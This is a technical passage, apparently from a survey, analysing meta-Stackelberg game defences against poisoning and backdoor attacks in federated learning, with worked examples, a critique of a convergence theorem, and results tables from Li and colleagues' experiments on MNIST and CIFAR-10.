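The second part approximates the response term. For large λ, the two attackers differ by about (1/λ)·(−∇²_φφ J_A)⁻¹ ∇_φ J_D. Multiplying the resulting change in ∇_θ J_A by λ gives the same product as implicit differentiation, without computing any second derivatives.

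In the worked example the attacker's highest return is always 0, so the penalised objective is

−½(θ − 1)² − φ − ½λ(φ − θ)².

Setting the derivative with respect to φ to zero gives φ = θ − 1/λ. Substituting this into the derivative with respect to θ leaves −θ, so the solution is θ = 0 and φ = −1/λ. The attack is wrong by 1/λ, which vanishes as λ grows. The defence is exact for every λ in this game, but this does not hold in general. The penalised objective also overstates the defender's return by 1/(2λ), so a final test needs the ordinary attacker, φ*.

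The table compares the methods on this game. The last column gives the defender's return once the attacker has fully trained against the final defence.

| Method | Final θ | Defender's return |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Implicit, damping 10 | 0.91 | −0.91 |
| Implicit, damping 1 | 0.5 | −0.63 |
| Implicit, damping 0.1 | 0.09 | −0.504 |
| Unrolled, one step of ½ | 0.5 | −0.63 |
| Unrolled, three steps of ½ | 0.125 | −0.508 |
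| Penalty, any λ | 0 | −0.5 |

These results assume exact gradients, which favours the penalty method. With sampled episodes, the program subtracts two noisy gradients and multiplies the difference by λ. If each gradient has an independent error of about 0.01 and λ is 100, the error in the result is about 1.4, which is larger than the response term. Halving the bias by doubling λ requires about four times as many episodes to keep the noise the same. If the program updates θ and φ_λ together at the same rate, training becomes unstable in this game unless the steps are smaller than about 1/λ. Training two attackers also roughly doubles the computation in the inner loop.

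A poor φ* causes a different error. If φ* is stuck at a weak attack while φ_λ has found a stronger one, the estimated shortfall is negative, and the program rewards the defender for that negative value.

Penalty methods also break ties in the defender's favour. Suppose two attacks both give the attacker its highest return, but one leaves the defender's return unchanged and the other lowers it by 10. The penalty is zero for both, so the program selects the harmless one. This is the optimistic convention for Stackelberg equilibria, and it is risky for a defender who cannot steer the attacker towards the harmless choice. Implicit differentiation and unrolling instead use whichever attack the inner loop found.

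## A defence for several unknown attack types

Every method so far assumes that the defender knows the attacker's return J_A well enough to simulate it. But often a defender knows only that someone may attack. The attacker might want to ruin a model or plant a hidden weakness in it, and might use any of a dozen published methods. Game theorists model this uncertainty by giving the attacker a private type and the defender a probability distribution over types. The federated-learning defence of Li and colleagues starts from such a model. Its defender commits to a starting policy and a rule for adjusting it once the attack is under way.

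### The Bayesian Stackelberg Markov game

Li and colleagues say their approach to the game follows Sengupta and Kambhampati, who in 2020 studied defences that keep changing a system's configuration. A Bayesian Stackelberg Markov game extends an ordinary Markov game with a set Ξ of attack types and a prior distribution Q over them. A type ξ is drawn from Q before play begins. The attacker learns ξ, but the defender knows only Q. The type determines the attacker's available actions and reward function. The returns are now J_D(θ, φ, ξ) and J_A(θ, φ, ξ), and each type has its own attack parameters φ_ξ.

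In Li and colleagues' version, a type specifies the attacker's objective, its method, and the method's settings, such as the pattern that triggers a hidden weakness. If several devices attack in different ways, the list of their types counts as one joint type. *A First Order Meta Stackelberg Method for Robust Federated Learning* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2023), an earlier account of this defence by the same six researchers, distinguishes uncertain attacks from unknown ones. Uncertain attacks are in Ξ, though the defender cannot tell whether it faces one, and unknown attacks are outside Ξ.

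A Bayesian Stackelberg equilibrium solves the problem

maximise E_{ξ∼Q}[ J_D(θ, φ*_ξ, ξ) ] over θ, subject to φ*_ξ ∈ argmax over φ of J_A(θ, φ, ξ) for every ξ.

All attack types face the same defence, and each best-responds to it. The defender maximises its average return over the types, weighted by a distribution Q that the defender has to supply. Li and colleagues suggest putting every reported attack in the set of types Ξ and weighting each by how often it has occurred.

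### What a fixed policy leaves unused

Let the defence be a single number θ, such as the strictness of a filter, and suppose there are two equally likely types. To keep the example simple, both follow fixed scripts, so neither responds to the defence. The defender's return is

−½θ² against type A and −2(θ − 1)² against type B.

The best defence is θ = 0 against A and θ = 1 against B. The Bayesian equilibrium is θ = 0.8, where the defender gets −0.32 against A, −0.08 against B and −0.2 on average. A defender who knew the type would get 0 in both cases.

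The best fixed defence depends heavily on the prior. If A had a probability of 90%, the best fixed defence would be about 0.31, and its return against B would be −0.96. An attacker who could choose its script and wanted to do damage would then always choose B. A prior describes types drawn at random, so it is a poor model of an attacker who can pick the type the defender has neglected.

The attacker's moves reveal information about its type as play goes on. Pan and colleagues object that the equilibrium policy cannot use this information because the defender fixes the policy beforehand, for an average attacker. The policy can still react to the current state, but the state may not show which type produced it. A policy that remembers earlier moves could work out the type without changing its parameters. Li and colleagues mention recurrent networks, which have this kind of memory, as one way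 to adapt.

Game theory's standard answer is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. The defender keeps a belief p_t(ξ) about the type and updates it by Bayes' rule after each attacker action b_t:

p_{t+1}(ξ) = p_t(ξ)·π_ξ(b_t | s_t) / Σ_ξ′ p_t(ξ′)·π_ξ′(b_t | s_t)

If the moves so far are four times as likely under B as under A, the belief in B rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and the best defence rises from 0.8 to 0.94. Pan and colleagues argue that this approach fails in large systems. With continuous, high-dimensional types, the sum becomes an intractable integral. Finding equilibria in games with incomplete information is NP-hard, and no general method is known for dynamic games. The formula also requires a model of how each type behaves, and a type with a prior probability of zero stays at zero whatever the attacker does.

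### The meta-Stackelberg equilibrium

Meta-learning offers a cheaper way to adapt. It trains a starting point from which a few gradient steps are enough to handle a new task. Here, the defender plays θ for a while, records a batch of episodes τ, and moves to

θ′ = θ + η·∇̂_θ J_D(τ),

where ∇̂_θ J_D(τ) is the policy gradient estimated from τ and η is the step size. The episodes depend on the attacker, so the same rule leads to different defences against different types. The defender never has to name the type, but it does need to estimate its own rewards.

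The meta-Stackelberg equilibrium puts the adapted policy into both players' problems:

maximise E_{ξ∼Q} E_τ[ J_D(θ + η·∇̂_θ J_D(τ), φ*_ξ, ξ) ] over θ,

subject to φ*_ξ ∈ argmax over φ of E_τ[ J_A(θ + η·∇̂_θ J_D(τ), φ, ξ) ] for every ξ.

The attacker therefore responds to the defence as it will be after adaptation. Pan and colleagues point out that meta-learning against scripted attacks alone does not prepare the defender for this, because a learning attacker can find a way around the adapted defence.

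In the two-type example with exact gradients and η = 0.2, adaptation moves θ to 0.8θ against A and to 0.2θ + 0.8 against B. The average return after adaptation is

−0.16θ² − 0.04(θ − 1)²,

which is largest at θ = 0.2, where it equals −0.032. As a fixed defence, 0.2 would be much worse than 0.8, with an average return of −0.65. It is a good place to start because one step covers 80% of the distance to B's optimum but only 20% of the distance to A's. A defender who starts from 0.8 and adapts in the same way gets −0.104.

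In Pan and colleagues' more general definition, the defender chooses both θ and an adaptation rule Ψ, which turns θ and τ into a new policy. Since Ψ may return θ unchanged, the best choice of θ and Ψ is at least as good as the Bayesian equilibrium, except possibly when the attacker's best responses tie. In practice, both papers fix Ψ as one or more gradient steps and optimise only θ, which removes this guarantee. In the two-type game with η = 2, for example, even the best starting point gives −0.249, worse than the −0.2 from a fixed defence.

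An attacker can also manipulate the adaptation. If a type-B attacker imitates type A while the defender gathers episodes, the defender moves from 0.2 to 0.16 instead of 0.84. The defender's return against B is then −1.41 instead of −0.05, while the fixed defence of 0.8 would have returned −0.08. The definition accounts for this only partly. The episodes τ depend on φ, so a best-responding attacker considers its influence on the adaptation. But the same φ governs its moves before and after the adaptation, and those moves depend only on the current state, so the attacker can imitate another type and later stop only if the state shows which phase it is in. A real attacker has no such limit, and in Li and colleagues' design the adaptation lasts a fixed number of rounds, so an attacker who knows the schedule could behave harmlessly until it ends.

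### Meta-Stackelberg learning

The training algorithm runs in simulation, before the defender meets any real attacker. As before, a and b are the defender's and the attacker's step sizes.

```
META-STACKELBERG LEARNING
repeat N_D times:
    draw K attack types from Q
    for each drawn type ξ:
        play one batch with θ and φ_ξ, and set θ_ξ ← θ + η·(estimate of ∇_θ J_D)
        N_A times: play one batch with θ_ξ and φ_ξ,
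                   then φ_ξ ← φ_ξ + b·(estimate of ∇_φ J_A)
        play one batch with θ_ξ and φ_ξ, and estimate the defender's gradient g_ξ
    θ ← θ + a·(average of the K gradients g_ξ)
```

This is a full inner loop preceded by an adaptation step. The attacker trains against θ_ξ, the defence adapted to that attacker's type, not the shared starting point θ. The program skips the inner loop for scripted attacks. With K = 10 and N_A = 10, a round takes 120 batches, compared with 11 for a single attacker and no adaptation.

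Each type's attacker resumes from the parameters it reached when the program last drew that type, so the advantages and risks of warm starts described earlier apply to each attacker separately. With 30 types in Ξ and K = 10, an attacker trains in about one round out of three, and the defence keeps changing in the rounds between.

The inner loop does not quite solve the attacker's problem in the definition, because it holds θ_ξ fixed while φ_ξ changes. The attacker therefore learns to beat a given adapted defence but not to mislead the adaptation. As a result, the defence is never trained against an attacker that imitates another type.

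### Two sources of second derivatives

Second derivatives can enter the defender's gradient in two ways. One is through the response term, which is zero at the attacker's best response if the game is strictly competitive, as shown earlier.

The other source is the defender's own adaptation. The objective contains θ′ = θ + η·∇̂_θ J_D(τ), which already includes a gradient, so differentiating it produces a Hessian of the defender's return. Strict competitiveness does nothing about this one. With the attack fixed, the gradient of the defender's objective is

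∇_θ E_τ[ J_D(θ′) ] = E_τ[ (I + η·∇̂²_θθ J_D(τ))ᵀ ∇J_D(θ′) + J_D(θ′)·Σ_t ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t | s_t) ].

The first term comes from the chain rule. The second arises because θ also affects which episodes the defender collects, and it favours starting policies whose early actions produce informative episodes. Without such episodes, the defender cannot adapt well even from a good starting point.

Li and colleagues estimate the whole expression without bias, using a method that Fallah, Georgiev, Mokhtari and Ozdaglar published in 2021. The program plays episodes with θ to estimate the Hessian and compute θ′, then plays new episodes with θ′ to estimate ∇J_D(θ′). Training with this method is called debiased meta-learning. Each extra adaptation step adds another Hessian, and estimating them takes more episodes than Li and colleagues consider practical.

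They therefore use a shortcut, which they call Reptile, after an algorithm that Nichol, Achiam and Schulman introduced in 2018. It takes the plain policy gradient at the adapted policy, ∇J_D(θ′), and applies it to θ as if adaptation had no effect on the slope. This removes the Hessian, but also the second term of the formula, which contains only first derivatives and would have taken little computation to keep.

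In the two-type example, the missing factor, 1 + η·J_D″, is 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. Without it, the average gradient is 0.4 − 0.8θ, which is zero at θ = 0.5. The correct gradient, 0.08 − 0.4θ, is zero at θ = 0.2. Both papers cite Nichol and colleagues' argument that the biased gradient still points uphill, but in this game it points downhill when θ is between 0.2 and 0.5. Smaller adaptation steps reduce the error. With η = 0.05, gradient ascent settles at θ = 0.77 without the factor and 0.74 with it.

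Some versions of the algorithm, including the one in *A First Order Meta Stackelberg Method for Robust Federated Learning (Technical Report)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023), instead adapt the defence to each type and then move the starting point towards the average of the adapted policies. Nichol and colleagues called this kind of averaging Reptile. With a single adaptation step, the average of the adapted policies differs from θ by η times the ordinary average gradient, so the starting point settles at the best fixed policy. Averaging is useful only with several steps per type. In the example with η = 0.2, ten steps move the resting point from 0.8 to 0.53.

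| Rule for updating the starting point | Where θ settles | Average return after one adaptation step |
|---|---|---|
| Average of adapted policies, one step each | 0.8 | −0.104 |
| Gradient at the adapted policy | 0.5 | −0.05 |
| Full gradient (debiased) | 0.2 | −0.032 |

Here the shortcut achieves most of the possible improvement over a fixed defence, which returns −0.2. In general, its performance depends on how much the curvature of the defender's return differs between attack types.

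### The convergence theorem

J̄_D(θ, φ, ξ) and J̄_A(θ, φ, ξ) are the defender's and attacker's expected returns after adaptation, and V(θ) is the average of J̄_D over attack types when every attacker best-responds. Li and colleagues prove their theorem under the following assumptions.

- The game is strictly competitive, with r_D = c·r_A + d for the same constants c < 0 and d whatever the type.
- For every type, J̄_D and J̄_A have gradients that change at bounded rates as θ and φ change. The constants L₁₁, L₁₂, L₂₁ and L₂₂ bound these rates.
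- Both J̄_D and J̄_A satisfy the PL condition in φ with the same constant μ > 0, for every defence and every type, and μ is less than |c|·L₂₂.
- The defender's parameters lie in a closed, bounded set with diameter D_Θ, and V at the starting point is at most D_V below its maximum. The attackers' parameters have no limits.
- Policy gradients have a norm of at most G, and estimates from N_b episodes are unbiased with variance at most σ²/N_b. The 2024 paper states unbiasedness only for the attacker, but its proof uses it for the defender too.

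With step sizes of 1/L₂₂ for the attacker and 1/L for the defender, where L = L₁₁ + L₁₂L₂₁/μ, the algorithm reaches an ε-approximate first-order equilibrium in expectation. It needs

N_D of order ε⁻² outer steps, N_A of order log(1/ε) inner steps, and N_b of order ε⁻⁴ episodes per gradient estimate.

The explicit bound on the number of outer steps is 4·D_V·(2V_∞ + L·D_Θ)²/(L·ε²), where V_∞ is the larger of 1 and the largest gradient norm of V. If D_V, D_Θ and V_∞ are all 1 and L is 10, the bound is 5,760 steps for ε = 0.1 and 576,000 for ε = 0.01.

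Pan and colleagues note that ε⁻²·log(1/ε) gradient evaluations nearly match the known lower bound for smooth non-convex problems. That count excludes the episodes needed for each evaluation. The total number of episodes per sampled type is of order ε⁻⁶·log(1/ε), so making ε ten times smaller requires at least a million times as many episodes.

The proof has three steps. First, strict competitiveness makes ∇V equal to the average of ∇_θ J̄_D at the best responses, with no response term. Under the PL condition, a change in the defence moves some best response by at most L₂₁/μ times as much, so ∇V changes at a rate of at most L. Second, each inner step multiplies the attacker's remaining gap by ρ = 1 − μ/(|c|L₂₂) and adds a noise term proportional to σ²/N_b. The bias in the defender's gradient is proportional to the square root of the gap that remains after the inner steps. Third, each outer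 step raises V by at least L/2 times the squared length of the step, minus an error due to that bias. V cannot rise by more than D_V in total, so over many steps the average squared gradient must become small, and at least one iterate has a small gradient. The theorem does not identify this iterate, which need not be the last.

The batches are large because of the third step. For an average squared gradient of ε², the bias must be of order ε², so the attacker's gap must be of order ε⁴. Reducing noise of order σ²/N_b to that level requires N_b of order σ²/ε⁴. The inequality in the proof has σ² in the numerator. The printed formula for N_b has it in the denominator, which would mean that noisier estimates need fewer episodes, but the order in ε is the same in both.

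The proof covers only the debiased variant, because it assumes that the defender's updates follow an unbiased estimate of the average of ∇_θ J̄_D. The shortcut's gradient has a bias that does not shrink with ε, and in the two-type game the shortcut settles where the true gradient is −0.12. Both papers still use the shortcut in their experiments.

The proof also ignores noise in the outer steps. Pan and colleagues leave the sampling analysis of the outer loop to future work. Li and colleagues omit the variance from drawing only K types and state that this does not affect the orders. With a constant step size, however, this variance keeps the expected squared gradient above a certain level. At θ = 0.2 in the example, a single drawn type gives a gradient of either −0.128 or 0.128, although the average is zero. If there are few types, using all of them in every round solves the problem. Otherwise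 K has to grow as ε shrinks, or the steps have to get smaller.

Strict competitiveness is a strong assumption in a game about unknown types. If the defender's reward does not depend on the type, then every attacker with r_D = c·r_A + d has the same goal, which is to minimise the defender's return. Types can then differ in their abilities but not in their objectives, even though the objective is one of the three parts of a type. Li and colleagues say that attacks meant only to ruin the model make the game zero-sum. Pan and colleagues claim that backdoor attacks, which make a model misread inputs containing a secret trigger, also fit the assumption. But a backdoor attacker and the defender both want the model to work well on ordinary inputs. Unless the defender's reward also changes with the type to oppose each attacker exactly, the response term from the previous section reappears.

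The PL assumption on J̄_D appears to contain a sign error. As printed, it bounds the distance from J̄_D to its maximum over φ, but the attacker seeks the minimum. It therefore makes every zero-gradient attack the best one for the defender, while the condition on J̄_A makes every such attack the best one for the attacker. In a strictly competitive game, both can be true only if the choice of attack makes no difference. The natural fix is to drop the condition on J̄_D, because the standard inner-loop argument requires only the one on J̄_A.

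### Stationary for each type, or only on average

With several types, Li and colleagues' approximate equilibrium applies the two inequalities given earlier to every ξ in Ξ, using the returns after adaptation. The defender's inequality becomes

∇_θ J̄_D(θ*, φ*_ξ, ξ) · (θ − θ*) ≤ ε for every allowed θ within distance 1 of θ*.

The attacker's inequality is appropriate, because each type maximises its own return. The defender's inequality requires that no small change of θ improve the defender's return against any single type. A defender who maximises the average return over types need not reach such a point, because at its optimum a change that helps against one type usually hurts against another, and only the average effect is zero.

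The two-type game is a counterexample to Li and colleagues' existence theorem, described earlier, which states that an equilibrium in the printed sense exists with ε = 0. At the meta-Stackelberg equilibrium, θ = 0.2, the defender's gradient is −0.128 against A and 0.128 against B. This point meets the printed condition only if ε is at least 0.128. No other θ meets it with a smaller ε, so the game has no equilibrium in the printed sense for ε below 0.128, even if θ is restricted to an interval such as [−1, 2].

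Both of their proofs establish a weaker property. The existence proof defines the defender's objective as the average of J̄_D over Q and finds a fixed point for that average. The convergence proof bounds the gradient of the same average. A definition that matches them replaces the defender's inequality with

E_{ξ∼Q}[ ∇_θ J̄_D(θ*, φ*_ξ, ξ) ] · (θ − θ*) ≤ ε

and leaves the attacker's as it is. With a single type, the two versions agree.

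The 2023 versions, one by Pan and colleagues and the other an anonymous review copy of *A First Order Meta Stackelberg Method for Robust Federated Learning*, also state both inequalities for each ξ. Both add that the inequalities hold in expectation, since training uses sampled gradients. If that expectation also covers the random draw of the type, the defender's inequality becomes the averaged condition. But the stated reason is sampling noise, so this is probably not the intended meaning.

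The printed definition would guarantee that no small change could improve the trained defence against any attack in the set, but under the averaged definition the defence may be far from locally optimal against a particular attack, especially one to which Q gives little weight.

### Attacks outside the training set

Li and colleagues also bound how much the defender's return can change when it meets an attack that was not in training. Take m known attacks and one new attack, all with fixed policies, and a fixed starting point θ. Let d_i describe the distribution of whole episodes under attack i once the defender's own action probabilities are factored out, and let TV stand for the total variation distance. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, so it ranges from 0 to 1. The bound is

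| return against the new attack − average return against the known ones | ≤ (2ηG²/m)·Σ_i TV(d_new, d_i) + ((1 − γ^H)/(1 − γ))·TV(d_new, average of the d_i),

where both returns are after adaptation and H is the number of steps in an episode. The first term allows for the defender's adapting differently because it saw different episodes. The second allows for the adapted defence's meeting a different attack.

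The factor (1 − γ^H)/(1 − γ) is the highest possible return when each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, as the proof implicitly assumes. Two returns can never differ by more than that, so the bound is informative only when the distances are well below 1. This is hard to achieve because the distances compare whole episodes. Suppose there is one known attack, and the new attack copies it except in 1% of steps, where it does something the known attack never does. Over 200 steps, the probability of at least one deviation is 87%, so the distance is 0.87. With γ = 0.99, the highest possible return is about 87, and the second term alone allows a change of 75. If the new attack deviates in only 0.01% of steps, the distance falls to 0.02 and the second term to 1.7.

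The distance also doesn't measure how similar two actions are. Two attacks that choose their actions deterministically from a continuous range have a distance of 1 even if every action differs only in the tenth decimal place. Li and colleagues train their attackers with TD3, an algorithm that learns deterministic policies, so the bound gives no guarantee for a slightly perturbed copy of one of those attackers.

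The bound is most useful for an attacker who picks one of the known attacks at random before each episode. The new distribution is then the average of the known ones, so the second term is zero. The first term remains because the defender adapts to whichever attack it observed. The bound does not cover an unseen attacker that learns. That attacker's policy depends on the defence, so its distance from the training attacks is unknown until it has responded.

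## Results in federated learning

Li and colleagues tested their defence in federated learning. In each round of training, a server sends the current model to a random subset of the devices. Each of these devices trains the model on its own data and returns an update, and the server combines the updates into a new model. Because the server has no access to the data, malicious updates are hard to detect. In untargeted model poisoning, malicious devices send updates meant to make the model inaccurate for everyone. In a backdoor attack, a secret trigger, such as a small pattern added to an image, makes the model give an answer the attacker has chosen.

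### Federated learning as a game

Each step of the game is one training round. The state is the current model, and the attacker's action is the set of updates from whichever malicious devices the server has picked. The defender's action consists of three numbers:

- a limit on the size of an update, above which the server scales it down
- a trimming rate, which sets how many of the highest and lowest values the server discards for each weight before averaging
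- a setting for cleaning up the model after training, which controls either how tightly a method called NeuroClip bounds the activity of neurons or how much of the network a method called Prun removes

Each round, the server applies the clean-up to a copy of the model to calculate the reward. Devices receive a cleaned model only when they leave or when training ends, so this setting does not affect later rounds.

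The defender's reward is the negative of the cleaned model's loss (its average error) on ordinary data. A poisoning attacker wants that loss to be high, while a backdoor attacker wants a low loss on data that carries the trigger and the false label. As defined, the defender's reward gives it no reason to remove a backdoor that doesn't harm performance on ordinary data. A 2023 technical report by the same team (Li and colleagues) adds a term that rewards the defender when the backdoor fails.

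Whole networks are too large for either player to search over, so both players see only the model's last two hidden layers, and each chooses just three numbers.

### The set-up

The tests use two standard collections of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs in ten classes). In each round, the server picks ten of 100 devices. Training runs for 500 rounds on MNIST and 1,000 on CIFAR-10. Most backdoor attacks use five malicious devices, but one that splits its trigger among devices uses 20. The main text lists ten malicious devices for untargeted attacks, but the appendix lists 20. With five malicious devices, about 58% of rounds include none of them.

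The defender trains in simulation first. The server holds 100 real images for MNIST or 200 for CIFAR-10, and uses them to train a generative model that produces the rest of the simulated data. The simulated system has ten devices instead of 100. Both players learn with TD3. Pre-training lasts 100 iterations, each of which samples ten attacks and updates each player ten times per attack.

In the real system, the defence adapts for 50 rounds on MNIST and 100 on CIFAR-10. The server cannot measure its true reward, so it estimates the reward using generated images and images it reconstructs from the devices' updates. Li and colleagues expect the adaptation to cause no delay, because a server typically waits up to ten minutes for devices to respond and can update its policy in the meantime.

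The defence has two main versions. Meta-RL is trained against scripted attacks, while meta-SG (meta-Stackelberg game) is trained against attackers that are themselves trained by reinforcement learning and keep responding to the defence.

### Scripted attacks

The most detailed results are for meta-RL on CIFAR-10. Each cell below gives the model's accuracy, then the backdoor's success rate, both in per cent. IPM and LMP are untargeted attacks, BFL is a backdoor attack, and DBA is the backdoor attack with the split trigger. Plain averaging uses no defence. FLTrust weights each update by how well it agrees with one that the server computes from its own data.

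| Attack | Plain averaging | FLTrust | FLTrust + NeuroClip | Meta-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8 / 10.0 | 71.4 / 10.7 | 71.0 / 10.6 | 70.5 / 10.0 |
| IPM | 13.7 / 3.1 | 68.3 / 10.5 | 66.6 / 9.7 | 68.6 / 6.4 |
| LMP | 11.2 / 11.7 | 70.7 / 9.9 | 70.8 / 10.4 | 71.1 / 3.7 |
| BFL | 71.4 / 100 | 71.5 / 100 | 71.0 / 10.6 | 71.1 / 1.4 |
| DBA | 70.1 / 78.2 | 70.1 / 80.5 | 66.2 / 99.5 | 67.0 / 28.4 |
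| IPM + BFL | 31.0 / 82.2 | 69.1 / 100 | 68.2 / 2.7 | 69.5 / 0.3 |
| LMP + DBA | 11.2 / 18.2 | 70.1 / 76.2 | 60.3 / 84.2 | 69.3 / 21.4 |

Under the mixed IPM and BFL attack, meta-RL has the highest accuracy and the lowest backdoor success rate, but its lead over FLTrust with NeuroClip is small. Their accuracies differ by 1.3 points, and both defences have effectively removed the backdoor, since the success rate is about 10% even without an attack.

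The split-trigger attack gives stronger evidence. Meta-RL cuts the attack's success rate to 28.4%. The best baseline, a combination of clipping and medians that the table omits, cuts it only to 62.6% and has an accuracy of 49.4%. However, 28.4% is still nearly three times the rate without an attack.

Some baselines do better than meta-RL on one of the two measures. FLTrust is more accurate when there is no attack and in every row with DBA, although it does little to stop that backdoor. Plain averaging has a lower backdoor rate than meta-RL under LMP and DBA combined, but only because the attack has ruined the model (11.2% is close to guessing among ten classes). The entry for FLTrust with NeuroClip under BFL matches the entry without an attack to four decimal places, which may be a copying error.

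Attempts to tune a single setting by hand best show the value of adjusting several. Tightening a fixed limit on update size from 0.2 to 0.05 lowered DBA's success rate from 99.9% to 43.9%, but also lowered accuracy from 63.1% to 36.1%. The tightest NeuroClip setting eliminated the backdoor but left accuracy at 25.2%. Meta-RL, which can change all its settings from round to round, kept accuracy at 67.0%.

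None of these attacks adapts to the defence, so the table does not test the leader-follower part of the method. According to the main text, meta-RL was also pre-trained on all four attacks, and only the mixtures were new. One paragraph of the appendix, however, lists a different training set, with three untargeted attacks and no backdoors.

### Learned attacks

To test meta-SG, the team trained attackers by reinforcement learning before the first round, each against the defence it would face. In Li and colleagues' technical report, meta-SG reached about 90% accuracy on MNIST and 70% on CIFAR-10 against the untargeted version of this attack, roughly what plain averaging achieves without an attack. Krum, an established rule that keeps the update closest to its neighbours, failed badly. Meta-RL recovered slowly on MNIST and, in the 2024 tests, failed to adapt on CIFAR-10.

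Training against learned attackers left meta-SG slightly weaker than meta-RL against LMP, an attack that only meta-RL had trained on. In the technical report's test, meta-RL did better by less than 5% near the end of training. The 2024 paper adds a third version, trained on both scripted and learned attacks, which did slightly better than meta-SG under LMP.

On MNIST, Li and colleagues also compared backdoor success rates under meta-SG and CRFL, a defence that clips updates and adds noise. Against a learned backdoor attack, the rate was 21.0% with meta-SG and 89.9% with CRFL. Against BFL, the rates were 0.9% and 42.5%. CRFL was marginally better against DBA, at 21.5% to meta-SG's 22.6%. The comparison does not include accuracy on ordinary images, which either defence could have reduced.

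These results are the best evidence for the Stackelberg part of the method, but they do not isolate its effect. Meta-SG differs from meta-RL in two ways: it was trained against stronger attacks, and those attacks kept changing in response to it. The papers do not test a defence trained against frozen copies of the learned attackers, which would show how much the changing attacks matter. The gain could come largely from training against the right kind of attack.

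The test attackers also trained against the starting policy, although the meta-Stackelberg equilibrium requires training against the adapted one. They may therefore be badly suited to the defence they face a hundred rounds later, which would make meta-SG look more robust than it is.

Li and colleagues tested meta-SG against two adaptive attacks it had not been trained against. Its accuracy was 86.9% and 87.2%, slightly higher than the 86.5% it reached against the attack used in training. They present this as a sign that the defence generalises. But the attack behind the 87.2% figure is a restricted version of the training attack that can choose only one number instead of three, so one would expect it to do less damage.

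### How much the defender must know about a backdoor

The backdoor tests on CIFAR-10 vary what the defender knows. In the white-box test, the defender knows the trigger and the target label and trains on the devices' real data. Meta-SG removed the backdoor and kept high accuracy on ordinary images. The authors call this an upper bound that may not be practical.

In the black-box tests, the defender knew either the trigger or the label, but not both. When it knew only the trigger, it trained against attacks on all ten labels. The results were unstable because the policy sometimes defended the wrong label even after adapting. When it knew only the label, it trained against artificial triggers designed to be as harmful as possible, and the backdoor still succeeded nearly 50% of the time at the end of training. The fixed defences did worse, but a real defender would usually know neither the trigger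 nor the label.

A grey-box version did better, with a reported mitigation of nearly 70%. The figure is hard to interpret because both papers give it but define grey-box differently. In the 2023 report, the defender trains with partial advance knowledge, such as pieces of the true trigger. In the 2024 paper, the defender starts with no more knowledge than the black-box defender, but while adapting it reconstructs images from the devices' updates and uses them to work out the trigger.

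The second definition is more realistic because it requires no inside information, but it fits poorly with the purpose of federated learning, which is to keep people's data away from the server. Li and colleagues blur the reconstructed images and argue that this protects privacy, but they do not measure how much private information remains.

### Removing parts of the method

The appendix tests pre-training and adaptation separately, under the IPM attack.

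| Method | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging, no attack | 90.2% | 70.8% |
| Pre-training without adaptation | 61.3% | 12.8% |
| Adaptation from a random policy | 41.3% | 37.6% |
| Model trained only on the server's real images | 41.3% | 26.0% |
| Model trained only on generated images | 56.8% | 38.3% |

The full method reached 89.5% accuracy on MNIST with meta-SG and 68.6% on CIFAR-10 with meta-RL, so pre-training and adaptation are both necessary. On CIFAR-10, the pre-trained policy did little better than guessing before it adapted, and worse than a random policy that had adapted. This fits the earlier two-type example, in which the best starting point was a poor fixed defence. Li and colleagues blame the failure on the mismatch between the simulation and the real system. Whatever the cause, the model has weak protection in the first rounds.

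The quality of the server's own data matters too. Under IPM, meta-SG reached 89.5% accuracy with 100 real MNIST images, 85.5% with 60, and 69.0% with 20, which left two digits unrepresented. Skewing the 100 images towards one digit also reduced accuracy, to 75.7% in the most skewed case.

The defence coped better when the defender had trained on the attack itself and was unsure only about its scale. In one test, the defender knew only that between 5% and 50% of devices were malicious, and it trained against the LMP attack across that range. It then had the highest accuracy of the three defences compared, whether the true share was 20%, 30% or 40%.

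### Where the experiments depart from the theorem

The experiments use Reptile, a first-order shortcut that the convergence theorem does not cover, and take ten adaptation steps instead of one. Pan and colleagues support the substitution only with numerical results.

Using TD3 takes the experiments further from the theorem, which assumes unbiased policy gradients. TD3 follows the gradient of a learned critic, which is biased wherever the critic is wrong. Li and colleagues describe generating one episode per sampled attack in each iteration, while the theorem requires large batches. They also stop the attacker after ten updates and do not report how close it is to a best response. The policies take only two layers of the model as input, so the defender cannot react to changes in the earlier layers, whereas the theorem assumes it observes the whole state.

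The backdoor rewards also break the assumption of strict competitiveness, as the previous section suggested they might. Let F be the loss on ordinary data and P the loss on triggered data with the attacker's label. In the 2023 version, when the two tasks have equal weight and the defender has guessed the label correctly, the rewards are

r_A = −½F − ½P and r_D = −½F + ½P,

which gives r_A = −r_D − F. The attack affects the extra F, so the algorithm leaves out a response term that it needs. The theorem therefore does not apply to the backdoor experiments, even if every other condition holds.

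The tables also give no measure of how much results vary between runs. Li and colleagues fixed the starting model and the random seeds so that the defences could be compared fairly, but a lead of one or two points in accuracy could disappear with another seed. The drop in DBA's success from 62.6% to 28.4% is probably too large to be due to chance.

The team that designed the defence obtained all these results on two small image datasets. The 2024 paper leaves some stronger attacks for future work, including edge-case backdoors, which exploit unusual inputs that honest devices rarely hold. It also proposes trying the method on language models.

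## What convergence proofs establish, and where they stop

The meta-Stackelberg theorem guarantees only convergence to a point with small gradients, which may be the defender's worst commitment. At a local equilibrium, the defender's commitment is at least as good as nearby alternatives. Only a global equilibrium guarantees that the trained defence is at least as good as every other defence in its class, and the theorems that prove convergence to a global equilibrium cover much simpler games. Goktas, Prakash and Greenwald (2023), in *Convex-Concave 0-Sum Markov Stackelberg Games*, prove such a theorem for games with a convex-concave structure. Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich (2021), in *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, prove one for games small enough that every policy can be written as a table.

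| Theorem | Game and assumptions | What training reaches | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Strictly competitive, attacker satisfies the PL condition | Small gradients | Order ε⁻² defender updates, log(1/ε) attacker updates for each |
| Fiez and colleagues | Start near the equilibrium, attacker's Hessian invertible | Local (differential) Stackelberg equilibrium | Guaranteed only in the limit |
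| Goktas and colleagues | Zero-sum, value concave for the defender, policies affine | Global Stackelberg equilibrium, to within ε + δ for the leader and δ for the follower | Order 1/(ε²δ²) noisy gradients |
| Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich | Zero-sum, finitely many states and actions, policies as tables | Defence within ε of the global best, on average over training | Polynomial in 1/ε and the size of the game |

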